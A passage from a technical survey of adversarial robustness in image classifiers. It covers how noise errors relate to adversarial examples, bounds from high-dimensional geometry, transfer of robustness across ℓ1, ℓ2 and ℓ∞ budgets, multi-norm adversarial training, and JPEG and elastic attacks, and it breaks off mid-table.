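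The nearest error to the clean photograph is 38.96 away, so no small adversarial change to it exists. The median noisy copy, however, is just inside the surface of the ball and only 0.16 from an error, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.23.

No real network has errors arranged like this, but the example shows that errors under noise don't mathematically guarantee adversarial examples for clean images. Inferring one from the other also requires the premise that boundaries near clean images are roughly flat, which only experiments can support.

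The opposite arrangement is a more serious problem for the proxy claim. An error region could be a thin spike whose tip almost touches the clean image. An attacker would find it, but random noise would almost never land in it. The theorem does not rule this out either, so a network could have adversarial examples near every clean image and still make almost no errors under random noise.

### Measurements on real classifiers

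Ford and colleagues tested how flat the boundaries of five real networks are. Three of the networks classified CIFAR-10 images. One of these had ordinary training, one was trained on noisy images, and one was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The other two were versions of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, one trained on noise and one not.

For each test image, they found the σ at which the network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong. They then used projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack behind adversarial training, to search for the error nearest to the clean image. If the boundary is flat, that distance should be 2.33 times σ. Most images came close to this prediction, so the networks' adversarial examples were about as near as their performance in noise would suggest. The adversarially trained network differed most, and its errors were further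 away than predicted.

An image's nearest error can be much closer than a flat decision boundary would suggest. When random noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with the poodle region were flat, that error rate would place it 0.246 from the photograph. An attack aimed at the poodle label succeeded at a distance of 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, causing the network to label the panda an indri, a kind of lemur.

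To compare the networks with the theorem, the researchers made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked each copy with 200 steps of PGD. The median distances to the resulting errors were close to the theoretical limit, so these networks could hardly become more robust around noisy images without also making fewer errors in noise.

Training results also suggest that the two kinds of error are related. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network more tolerant of noise, and training on noise made it somewhat harder to attack. Each method helped most with the problem it targeted. Results for corruptions such as fog were less consistent. Even for noise there was an exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small adversarial changes better but did no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

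They also suggest random noise as a simple check for gradient masking, since adding noise requires no gradient. Several defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, did not improve performance under noise. The check can raise a false alarm, as it did for the MNIST network, whose resistance to small changes did improve. Failing the check is therefore a reason to suspect a defence, but not proof that it is useless.

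### How far random noise falls short of the worst case

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, took the distance to the decision boundary as given and worked out how much random noise a classifier can tolerate.

A random direction in n dimensions is almost at right angles to any particular direction, so moving one unit in a random direction typically changes the distance to a flat boundary by only about 1/√n. Crossing a flat boundary at distance d therefore takes a random change of length about √n·d. For a 224×224 colour image, √n is about 388. The boundary in the earlier example was 0.23 away, so a random change would typically need a length of about 90 to reach it. That is why noise of length 39 caused an error only 1% of the time.

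Halving the noise in that example to σ = 0.05 reduces the error rate from 1% to about two in a million, but the adversarial example is still 0.23 away. A network can thus be very easy to attack yet almost never make errors under moderate noise, so an adversarial example alone is poor evidence that noise will cause trouble. The distance to adversarial examples is more informative for comparing networks. If their boundaries are flat, a network whose boundaries are twice as far away can withstand twice as much noise at the same error rate.

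Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen directions and picks the worst change among them. The smallest successful change then has a length of about

$$\sqrt{n/m}\;\cdot d$$

If an attacker controls m of an input's n dimensions, m = n is the ordinary worst case and m = 1 is random noise. An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, and that change may still be invisible. On four image classifiers, including two for ImageNet, the average length at m = n/100 was within 10% of the prediction. One demonstration restricted the changes to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. The network labelled the altered photograph a pineapple, although it looked the same as the original.

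This result supports the proxy claim more strongly than the figures for pure noise do, because it shows that a network vulnerable to a fully chosen change is also vulnerable to changes that are mostly random and only slightly chosen. The mathematics again requires a nearly flat boundary, and this condition becomes stricter as m shrinks. Fawzi and colleagues estimated from pictures of the boundary that it was flat enough for m as small as a thousandth of n.

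The factor √n also assumes that the noise spreads evenly over all directions. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, worked out the factor for Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlations between pixels. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, scaled so that its average squared length is 1, the factor is about

$$\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2}$$

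If the noise is independent and equal in every pixel, it must be about √n times as large as an attack to cause an error, where n is the number of pixels. If all the noise lies along w, the direction the classifier is most sensitive to, this factor drops to 1. A corruption that changes many pixels together could fall anywhere between the two, depending on how sensitive the network is to that pattern. Robustness to independent pixel noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to such corruptions.

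### A limit that applies to every classifier

If high dimensions alone made every classifier vulnerable, vulnerability would not be evidence that a particular model is poor. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, took a step toward showing that high dimensions have this effect. They proved a bound relating the error rate to the average distance to an error on a simple artificial dataset. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a more general limit.

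They assume that a smooth generative model produces the images. Such a model draws a list of k independent normal variables and turns it into an image, with the variables standing for things like lighting or the shape of an object. Smoothness means that moving a distance t in the space of variables changes the image by at most L·t. If no class makes up more than half of the data, any classifier satisfies

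$$P(\text{distance to a different label} \le \eta) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

Setting η = 2L gives a probability of at least 0.83. With suitable scaling, a typical image has a length of about √k. If L = 1, a change of 2 is about 20% of the image's length when k = 100, but only 2% when k = 10,000. When k is large, most images are therefore close to one with a different label, whatever the classifier.

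This bound also uses the isoperimetric inequality, but with the share of images in each class in place of the share of errors, so it applies even to a classifier that never makes a mistake. The small change might turn an image of a cat into one of a dog, in which case the new label would be correct. Fawzi and colleagues point out that under their assumptions small changes would fool people as well. If human vision withstands such changes, then no smooth generative model with many variables can describe natural images.

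The bound is therefore weak evidence that adversarial examples for today's networks are unavoidable. But it offers another explanation of why attacks transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, the probability that the same small change alters both labels is only 2δ lower than the bound for one classifier. Both classifiers could be excellent, so an attack can transfer between them even if they have no defect in common.

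### How typical an attack's direction is

If decision boundaries were flat, the distance to the nearest error would be closely related to noise tolerance. But researchers usually report attack success rates rather than this distance, and attacks can exploit places where the boundary bends. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe two-dimensional slices through the same network's decision regions in which the boundary looks almost flat in some directions and sharply curved in others.

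Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, devised a test of whether an attack has found a broad region of errors or an isolated spike:

1. Attack an image and record the direction v of the change, scaled to length 1.
2. Draw Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every pixel value, and add κ times v.
3. Rescale the result to the same size as the attack, measured in the same norm, and add it to the clean image.
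4. Repeat this 256 times and count how often the network gets the answer wrong.

The share of wrong answers estimates the directional perturbation risk. κ controls how strongly the noise is biased towards the attack. At κ = 0 the noise is purely random, and at very large κ it is practically the same as the attack. Rossolini uses the fourth root of n as a reference value for κ, which is about 19 for ImageNet images. At that value, the noise has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with the attack direction v, so the two are still nearly perpendicular.

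Rossolini attacked ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 steps succeeded on 100% of the images, but noise biased slightly towards its attack direction caused errors only 3.1% of the time. The one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) succeeded on 90.9% of the images, yet noise biased towards its attack direction caused errors 14.4% of the time.

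Strong attacks can be worse indicators of errors under random noise because of how they search. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and takes one large step, so it tends to succeed only if the errors in that direction cover a fairly wide area. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step and adjusts its direction until it finds an error, even in a narrow region. If noise is added to the direction PGD found, the resulting image usually falls outside that region.

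A strong attack can also succeed so often that its success rate no longer distinguishes between networks. The next table compares four ImageNet classifiers at the same budget. The last column uses an attack Rossolini designed to find broad error regions by averaging gradients over noisy directions around the current one.

| Network | Success of 20-step PGD | Success of FGSM | Risk around the attack designed to find broad regions |
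|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 96.2% | 23.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 90.9% | 17.8% |
| WideResNet-101 | 99.9% | 83.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B | 100% | 70.1% | 8.2% |

The four networks look equally bad under PGD. Under FGSM, they rank in the same order as in the last column, but four networks are too few to establish a rule.

A stronger attack is not always less representative. When Rossolini increased PGD's steps from 5 to 20 on ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 budget of 2, the risk around PGD rose from 5.4% to 6.9%. A multi-step version of FGSM with momentum succeeded on every image at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and still had a risk of 11.8%. How representative an attack is seems to depend more on how it searches than on how often it succeeds.

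The risk figures do not estimate errors under pure noise either. In so many dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.0026 with v, so a value of 0.05 would practically never occur by chance. Rossolini defends the reference value on the empirical grounds that the images most at risk there are still largely the ones most at risk in pure noise, though the agreement falls quickly as κ grows. The ℓ∞ figures are further complicated because rescaled Gaussian noise reaches the full 8/255 only in its most extreme pixel value, while FGSM changes nearly every value by that much. Under the ℓ2 budget, where the noise and the attack have the same overall length, the gap between the attacks remains, with 20.0% for FGSM and 6.9% for 20-step PGD.

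The network's confidence may be a better predictor of errors under random noise. At κ = 5, the network had classified most of the high-risk images with low confidence. Images it classified with high confidence had a risk near zero, even though an attacker could still change many of their labels.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Average accuracy in noise can hide rare failures, and worst-case accuracy treats a one-in-a-billion failure like a common one. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale between them. For a loss J and random changes r from a chosen distribution, their measure is

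$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_r\big[\,J(\theta, x+r, y)^q\,\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

With q = 1, the measure is the average loss. As q grows, large losses count for more, and in the limit only the worst loss counts. Suppose that 99.9% of the changes cause no loss and the other 0.1% cause a loss of 10. The measure is 0.01 at q = 1, about 0.32 at q = 2 and about 5 at q = 10, and it approaches 10 as q grows. A narrow error region and a broad one with the same worst loss therefore get different scores at any finite q.

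*Probabilistically Robust Learning* trains a model to withstand most changes within the budget, with a chosen tolerance for failures on the rest. It aims to avoid the loss of accuracy that adversarial training can cause by ruling out very rare failures. This standard may be closer to what the owner of a camera cares about if nobody is attacking it. It would be a poor guide for a malware filter, because an attacker needs only one of the failures that the tolerance allows.

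### Adversarial robustness as a lower bound

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly after every change within a budget. Those changes include random ones, so its accuracy under random noise within the budget cannot be lower. For example, a network with a true robust accuracy of 47% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 classifies at least 47% of images correctly under any noise that moves each pixel value by at most eight brightness steps, provided the noise leaves the correct answer unchanged.

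Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss errors. The guarantee therefore needs either a mathematical proof of robustness or confidence that the attack missed very few of them.

The guarantee is also weak for Gaussian noise, which is long and has no maximum size. An ℓ2 guarantee of 0.5 on a 224×224 image covers typical noise only up to σ = 0.0013, about a third of a brightness step. The isoperimetric inequality gives a much better bound when researchers measure robustness around noisy copies instead. If the median noisy copy is more than t from the nearest error, then

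$$\mu < \Phi(-t/\sigma)$$

With t = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the network gets fewer than three in ten million noisy copies wrong. A bad result gives no comparable guarantee.

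## Robustness across different limits on pixel changes

A network that withstands every pixel change allowed under one limit is also robust under any limit that allows only some of those changes. None of the usual ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits for images allows all the changes that another does, so whether robustness under one carries over to another also depends on the data and the network.

### How the usual budgets overlap

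A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. The usual ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing every value by the full amount gives an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with the ℓ2 budget can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

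Mathematicians call the set of all changes up to a given size a ball, and the maximum size its radius. The next table shows the largest ball of each type that fits inside each of the usual budgets, which is all that geometry guarantees:

| A network that withstands | must withstand ℓ∞ changes up to | ℓ2 changes up to | ℓ1 changes up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
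| ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 changes up to 12 | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

Real networks often do better than this. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, adversarially trained a medium-sized network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 against one norm at a time and attacked it with all three:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 |
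|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% |
| Against ℓ2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% |
| Against ℓ1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave 59.7% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget 16 times the guaranteed radius. Training against ℓ1 attacks defended against ℓ2 attacks almost as well as training against ℓ2 itself. Little robustness transferred between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in either direction. Robustness to ℓ2 attacks is therefore a fairly good proxy for robustness to ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks, and vice versa, but ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are poor proxies for each other.

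Robust accuracy under one budget can be a poor predictor of robust accuracy under another, even among networks trained against the same norm. Croce and Hein tested two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained against ℓ∞ changes. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the ResNet had 36.7% robust accuracy and the transformer had 35.6%. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, the ResNet had 15.6% and the transformer had 40.1%.

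ℓ1 attacks usually make large changes to a few values, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. This could explain the gap between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but attacks on ordinary networks rarely need such concentrated changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and limited how far an attack could change any single value. In all 18 combinations of three attacks and six ordinary networks, a limit of 32/255 or less was enough for the attack to keep at least 95% of its success. In 11 of them, a limit of 8/255 or less was enough, so those attacks also stayed inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Results for adversarially trained networks varied more. A plausible explanation is that ordinary networks have errors that both kinds of attack can reach, and that training against ℓ∞ removes these but leaves the errors that only a concentrated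 change can reach.

### When robustness to one type rules out another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that on some data no classifier can withstand both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes. In their artificial task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d faint ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

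Here α is a positive constant, and each faint feature is a normal variable with mean yη and variance 1. Suppose p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time. A single faint feature is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of +200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.04 can shift every faint feature's average from 0.02 to −0.02, which reverses the sum but barely affects x₀. The classifier that relies on the sum therefore fails under this attack, while the one that relies on x₀ withstands it. The outcomes switch under an ℓ1 budget of 2, which is enough to flip x₀ from +1 to −1 but can shift the sum by only 2.

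To see why no cleverer classifier can withstand both, take an input with label +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker reverse its faint features. It now has the x₀ of a +1 input and the faint features of a −1 input. Next, take an input with label −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker flip x₀. The result has exactly the same distribution, but the correct answer is now −1. Let p be the probability that a classifier answers +1 on inputs of this kind, and let q be the probability that it answers +1 on the opposite mixture. Then

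$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q), \qquad \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + q - p)$$

The two accuracies add up to 1 whatever the classifier does. Their average is 50%, no better than always answering +1.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. If the attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions in a grid of features, the average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

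The theorem shows that robustness to different perturbation types can conflict, but it doesn't prove that they conflict for photographs. In the artificial task, the attacks make the two classes truly indistinguishable, whereas people still recognise a photograph after either kind of small change. Tramèr and Boneh note that their data are much simpler than real images, but they suspect that the superficial patterns networks rely on share some properties with this simple data.

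### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh went on to measure the conflict on real images. They extended adversarial training to several perturbation types in two ways. The "max" method attacks each training image with every type and trains on whichever attack produces the highest loss. The "average" method trains on all of them:

$$\text{max:}\;\; \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_i \max_{r \in S_i} J(\theta, x+r, y)\Big] \qquad \text{average:}\;\; \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{r \in S_i} J(\theta, x+r, y)\Big]$$

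Sᵢ is the set of changes allowed under type i. The appropriate test for security is union accuracy, the share of images that a network still gets right when the attacker may pick a different perturbation type for each image. On CIFAR-10, with a wide ResNet, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 7.8, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
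| Against ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Against ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Average of both | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max of both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If there were no conflict, a single network could match both specialists and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The best network fell five points short, a real loss but far from the mutual exclusion in the theorem. Both networks trained on the two attacks reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, so the shortfall comes from failing to generalise to new images, possibly because the networks memorised more.

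The last row also partly supports the proxy claim. If failures under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks were independent among images the network classifies correctly without an attack, the union accuracy would be about 45%. It was 61.1%, so an image that withstood one attack nearly always withstood the other. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are simply easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation type. If so, failure under one attack would be evidence that an image is harder to classify robustly in general, even where robustness transfers poorly between differently trained networks.

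The results on MNIST were much worse. With limits of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1, separate networks reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% respectively against the attacks they had trained on. A single network trained with the max method had a union accuracy of only 52.4%.

Gradient masking was part of the problem, and it could easily have been mistaken for robustness transfer. Under projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 budget, the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks had 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the network trained against ℓ2 attacks. But an attack that uses only the network's predictions, without gradients, reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%.

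Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in its first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an ℓ∞ attacker limited to 0.3 can't push them over the threshold. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels well past it, but below the threshold the gradient gives almost no indication of which pixels to choose. The networks trained on all three norms also learned this thresholding, so they were less robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than they appeared.

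### Attacks that mix types

An attacker might also combine perturbation types on a single image, for example by using 40% of the ℓ∞ budget and 60% of the ℓ1 budget. For a linear classifier this brings no advantage. Suppose the worst ℓ∞ attack can shift the classifier's score by A and the worst ℓ1 attack can shift it by B. Using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other shifts the score by at most

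$$\beta A + (1-\beta)B \;\le\; \max(A, B)$$

This argument doesn't apply to rotations, because a rotation isn't a bounded amount added to each pixel. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing rotations with ℓ∞ changes can be a stronger attack than using either alone, even against a linear classifier, so robustness to each type separately is not always enough. In their experiments, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes reduced the accuracy of the max-trained CIFAR-10 network only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, for networks trained on both types.

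### What robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ implies for ℓ2

Since the ℓ2 norm lies between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, a network that withstands both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations should have some robustness to ℓ2 perturbations. Croce and Hein (2019) calculated exactly how much in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*.

For an arbitrary classifier, only the two balls themselves are safe. The shortest change outside both has an ℓ2 length of

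$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

where d is now the number of values in the image. With ε₁ = 12, ε∞ = 8/255 and d = 3,072, this is about 0.22. The change in question moves one value by eight brightness steps and every other value by about one. The ℓ1 budget alone already guarantees almost the same radius, so adding the ℓ∞ budget hardly helps.

For an affine classifier, which is a linear one with a constant added, the guarantee is much stronger. Its boundary is flat, so the region where it gives the right answer is a half-space. Any half-space that contains two points also contains the line between them. If it contains both balls, it must therefore contain their convex hull, the set of all points on straight lines between points in either ball. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has radius

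$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - a + a^2}}$$

where a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. Here ε₁/ε∞ is 382.5, so a = 0.5 and the radius is 12/√382.25 ≈ 0.61, nearly three times the radius for an arbitrary classifier. That is enough to cover the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The radius is very close to √(ε₁ε∞), and it is easy to see why. Let w be the classifier's weights and m its margin, the amount by which the score would have to fall to change the answer. An ℓ1 attacker does best by changing the value with the largest weight, so robustness to ℓ1 means ε₁‖w‖∞ ≤ m. An ℓ∞ attacker changes every value, so robustness to ℓ∞ means ε∞‖w‖₁ ≤ m. For any list of weights, ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞, and therefore

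$$\|w\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{m}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}}$$

An ℓ2 change of length ε₂ can shift the score by at most ε₂‖w‖₂, so it can't change the answer if ε₂ is below √(ε₁ε∞). Unlike the weaker guarantee, this one doesn't shrink as images get larger.

### Why the guarantee fails for deep networks

A network built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, divides the space of images into many regions and acts as a different affine classifier in each. The stronger guarantee applies only within the region containing the image. Outside that region, the decision boundary may bend inwards between the two balls and come within 0.22 of the image, even though the network makes no errors in either ball.

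In 2019, Croce and Hein therefore trained networks to have larger regions. They proved robustness to all three norms at once, but only for small networks and small budgets. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, they certified 35.4% of test images. Clean accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network of the same kind. For networks trained by other methods, at most 2% of the images could be certified, although attacks failed on up to about half of them.

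Croce and Hein found in later experiments that the rule for affine classifiers still works as a rough prediction. They briefly fine-tuned a ResNet-18, already trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with several pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets. All the pairs had the same √(ε₁ε∞), so the rule predicts the same ℓ2 robustness for each, whereas the radius guaranteed by the two balls alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The fine-tuned networks had similar ℓ2 robustness. This is good evidence against strongly bent boundaries between the balls, but it comes from one network design and one dataset.

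### Training for several norms in practice

If robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks also gives robustness to ℓ2 attacks, training on ℓ2 attacks is unnecessary. Croce and Hein's method, E-AT, uses either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch of images, and more often picks the type that currently causes more errors. E-AT takes about as much computation as training against one norm, while the max method takes around three times as much.

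Three passes through the training data with E-AT raised the ℓ1 accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 from 7.7% to 48.7%. Its ℓ2 accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.1%, almost matching the ℓ2 specialist, although these passes included no ℓ2 attacks. Its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. Its union accuracy was 42.2%, about the same as after further training with the max method.

The loss was greater for a much larger network that was one of the most robust to ℓ∞ attacks at the time. Its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%, while its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, then the highest reported. Training the same network further against ℓ1 alone gave 70.2% accuracy under ℓ1 attack but only 33.9% under ℓ∞. A network can thus quickly lose robustness it already has if later training doesn't maintain it.

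On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ had no robustness to ℓ1 changes of up to 255. A single pass with E-AT raised its ℓ1 robustness to 24.0% and its union accuracy to 21.7%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 62.9% to 58.0%.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have continued to train models on the attacks they want the models to resist. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, studies a newer training algorithm and uses a procedure that picks one norm for each batch. *S2O* (2026) reports the highest union accuracy so far for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights. One of its two sets of budgets combines an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Any change within that ℓ∞ limit has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so the ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ ball. True robustness to ℓ2 would guarantee robustness to ℓ∞ at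 these limits, which makes that union easier to defend than its three budgets might suggest.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *Generalist++* (2025), which compares its method with E-AT and the newer *RAMP* (2024), defines "union" as the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy. By that measure, the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 in Croce and Hein's first comparison would score 53.9%. Its accuracy would be at most 48.1% against an attacker who could choose either norm, and 6.3% against one who could also use ℓ1.

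### Larger and smaller budgets of one type

A larger limit allows every change that a smaller limit of the same type allows, so a network that withstands all ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 on an image also withstands all those up to 4/255. But a network trained at 8/255 isn't necessarily the most robust one at smaller limits, because it loses some accuracy on unaltered images.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate ResNet-18 at each of five ℓ∞ budgets and tested every network at all five. These are their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients:

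| Training budget | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 27.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 83.7% | 71.3% | 41.1% | 7.1% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 82.9% | 75.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 80.6% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 31.3% |

Robustness carries over well to smaller limits on pixel changes and, to some extent, to larger ones. When tested at 8/255, the network trained at 4/255 reached most of the accuracy of the network trained at 8/255, but the one trained at 1/255 reached less than a quarter of it. The best training limit was usually the same as the test limit, though at a test limit of 4/255 the network trained at 8/255 did slightly better than the one trained at 4/255.

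Hou and Liu propose replacing the five networks with one, the Threat Conditional Network, which takes the expected limit on pixel changes as an extra input. An added module, which increases the number of parameters by only 4.6%, uses that limit to rescale the network's internal activity. The limit varies at random during training.

They say that their network matches or surpasses the specialists at every limit on pixel changes under all the attacks they tried, but their figures contradict this. At a limit of 8/255, their network had 45.2% accuracy under projected gradient descent, against 43.1% for the specialist, but only 25.3% under AutoAttack, against 31.3%. With a larger network, the figures were 24.5% and 37.5%. The steep fall under the stronger attack may mean that gradient masking accounts for some of the apparent robustness.

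The network also has to be set for the attacker's limit on pixel changes, which a defender rarely knows. When Hou and Liu set the expected limit to 0, clean accuracy was 93.9%, but accuracy under attack at 8/255 was only 11.7%, even with projected gradient descent. Setting the expected limit to 8/255 raised accuracy under that attack to 45.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.4%. A defender who must choose one setting in advance therefore still has to trade clean accuracy for robustness.

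## Robustness to attacks not seen in training

An attacker can change pixel values within an ℓp limit, but can also warp an image, draw patterns over it or alter its compressed form, and defenders rarely know which to expect. An unforeseen attack is of a type absent from the model's training. Networks trained to resist small pixel changes withstand many unforeseen attacks better than ordinary networks. But the benefit varies between attacks, and very strong training against one type can reduce robustness to others.

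### Five types of attack on one network design

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet categories. They used 32 attacks, covering five types at six or seven budgets each. Three of the types are the familiar ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

The fourth type works on JPEG's description of an image. JPEG compression describes each small block of pixels as a mixture of wave patterns, and the attack may change the strength of every pattern by at most ε:

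$$\|\mathrm{JPEG}(x) - \mathrm{JPEG}(x')\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the original image and x′ the attacked one. The fifth type, elastic deformation, moves the contents of the image instead of recolouring them. Each pixel takes its colour from a nearby point, and the displacements vary smoothly across the image. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel can greatly change the pixel values along it, so a warp that people barely notice may lie far outside the usual ℓp bounds.

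Kang and colleagues adversarially trained networks against each type of attack at a range of budgets, then tested every network against all 32 attacks. Each attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong label, so the accuracies are higher than they would be if any wrong answer counted as a success.

The results form a grid with a row for each trained network and a column for each attack. Each column shows how the networks do against the same attack, and each row shows how one network does against different attacks. Comparisons along a row are informative only if the attacks are about equally strong. If networks had a single general robustness, the more robust of two networks would do better in every column. When one network does clearly better than another in some columns and clearly worse in others, a single number cannot describe their robustness.

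### Why budgets need calibrating

An ℓ∞ budget of 8 lets an attack change each pixel value by up to eight brightness steps, while an elastic budget of 8 limits how far pixels move. Because there is no natural way to convert one into the other, Kang and colleagues chose a separate range of budgets for each attack type. The smallest budget should be so weak that training against it hardly reduces accuracy on clean images. The largest should either defeat even networks trained against it much of the time or change the images enough to confuse people.

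They also show that mismatched ranges can mislead. To test this, they removed the weakest ℓ1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the strongest ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks from their own grid. The ℓ1 attack then looked stronger than the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, and training against other types seemed to give almost no protection against elastic deformation. Both impressions were false. In the full grid, training against other types does protect against weak elastic attacks.

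Even with well-chosen ranges, individual budgets may not match. In an early version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), the same group measured how accurate networks could be under attacks they had trained against:

| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy after ℓ2 training | JPEG budget | Accuracy after JPEG training |
|---|---|---|---|
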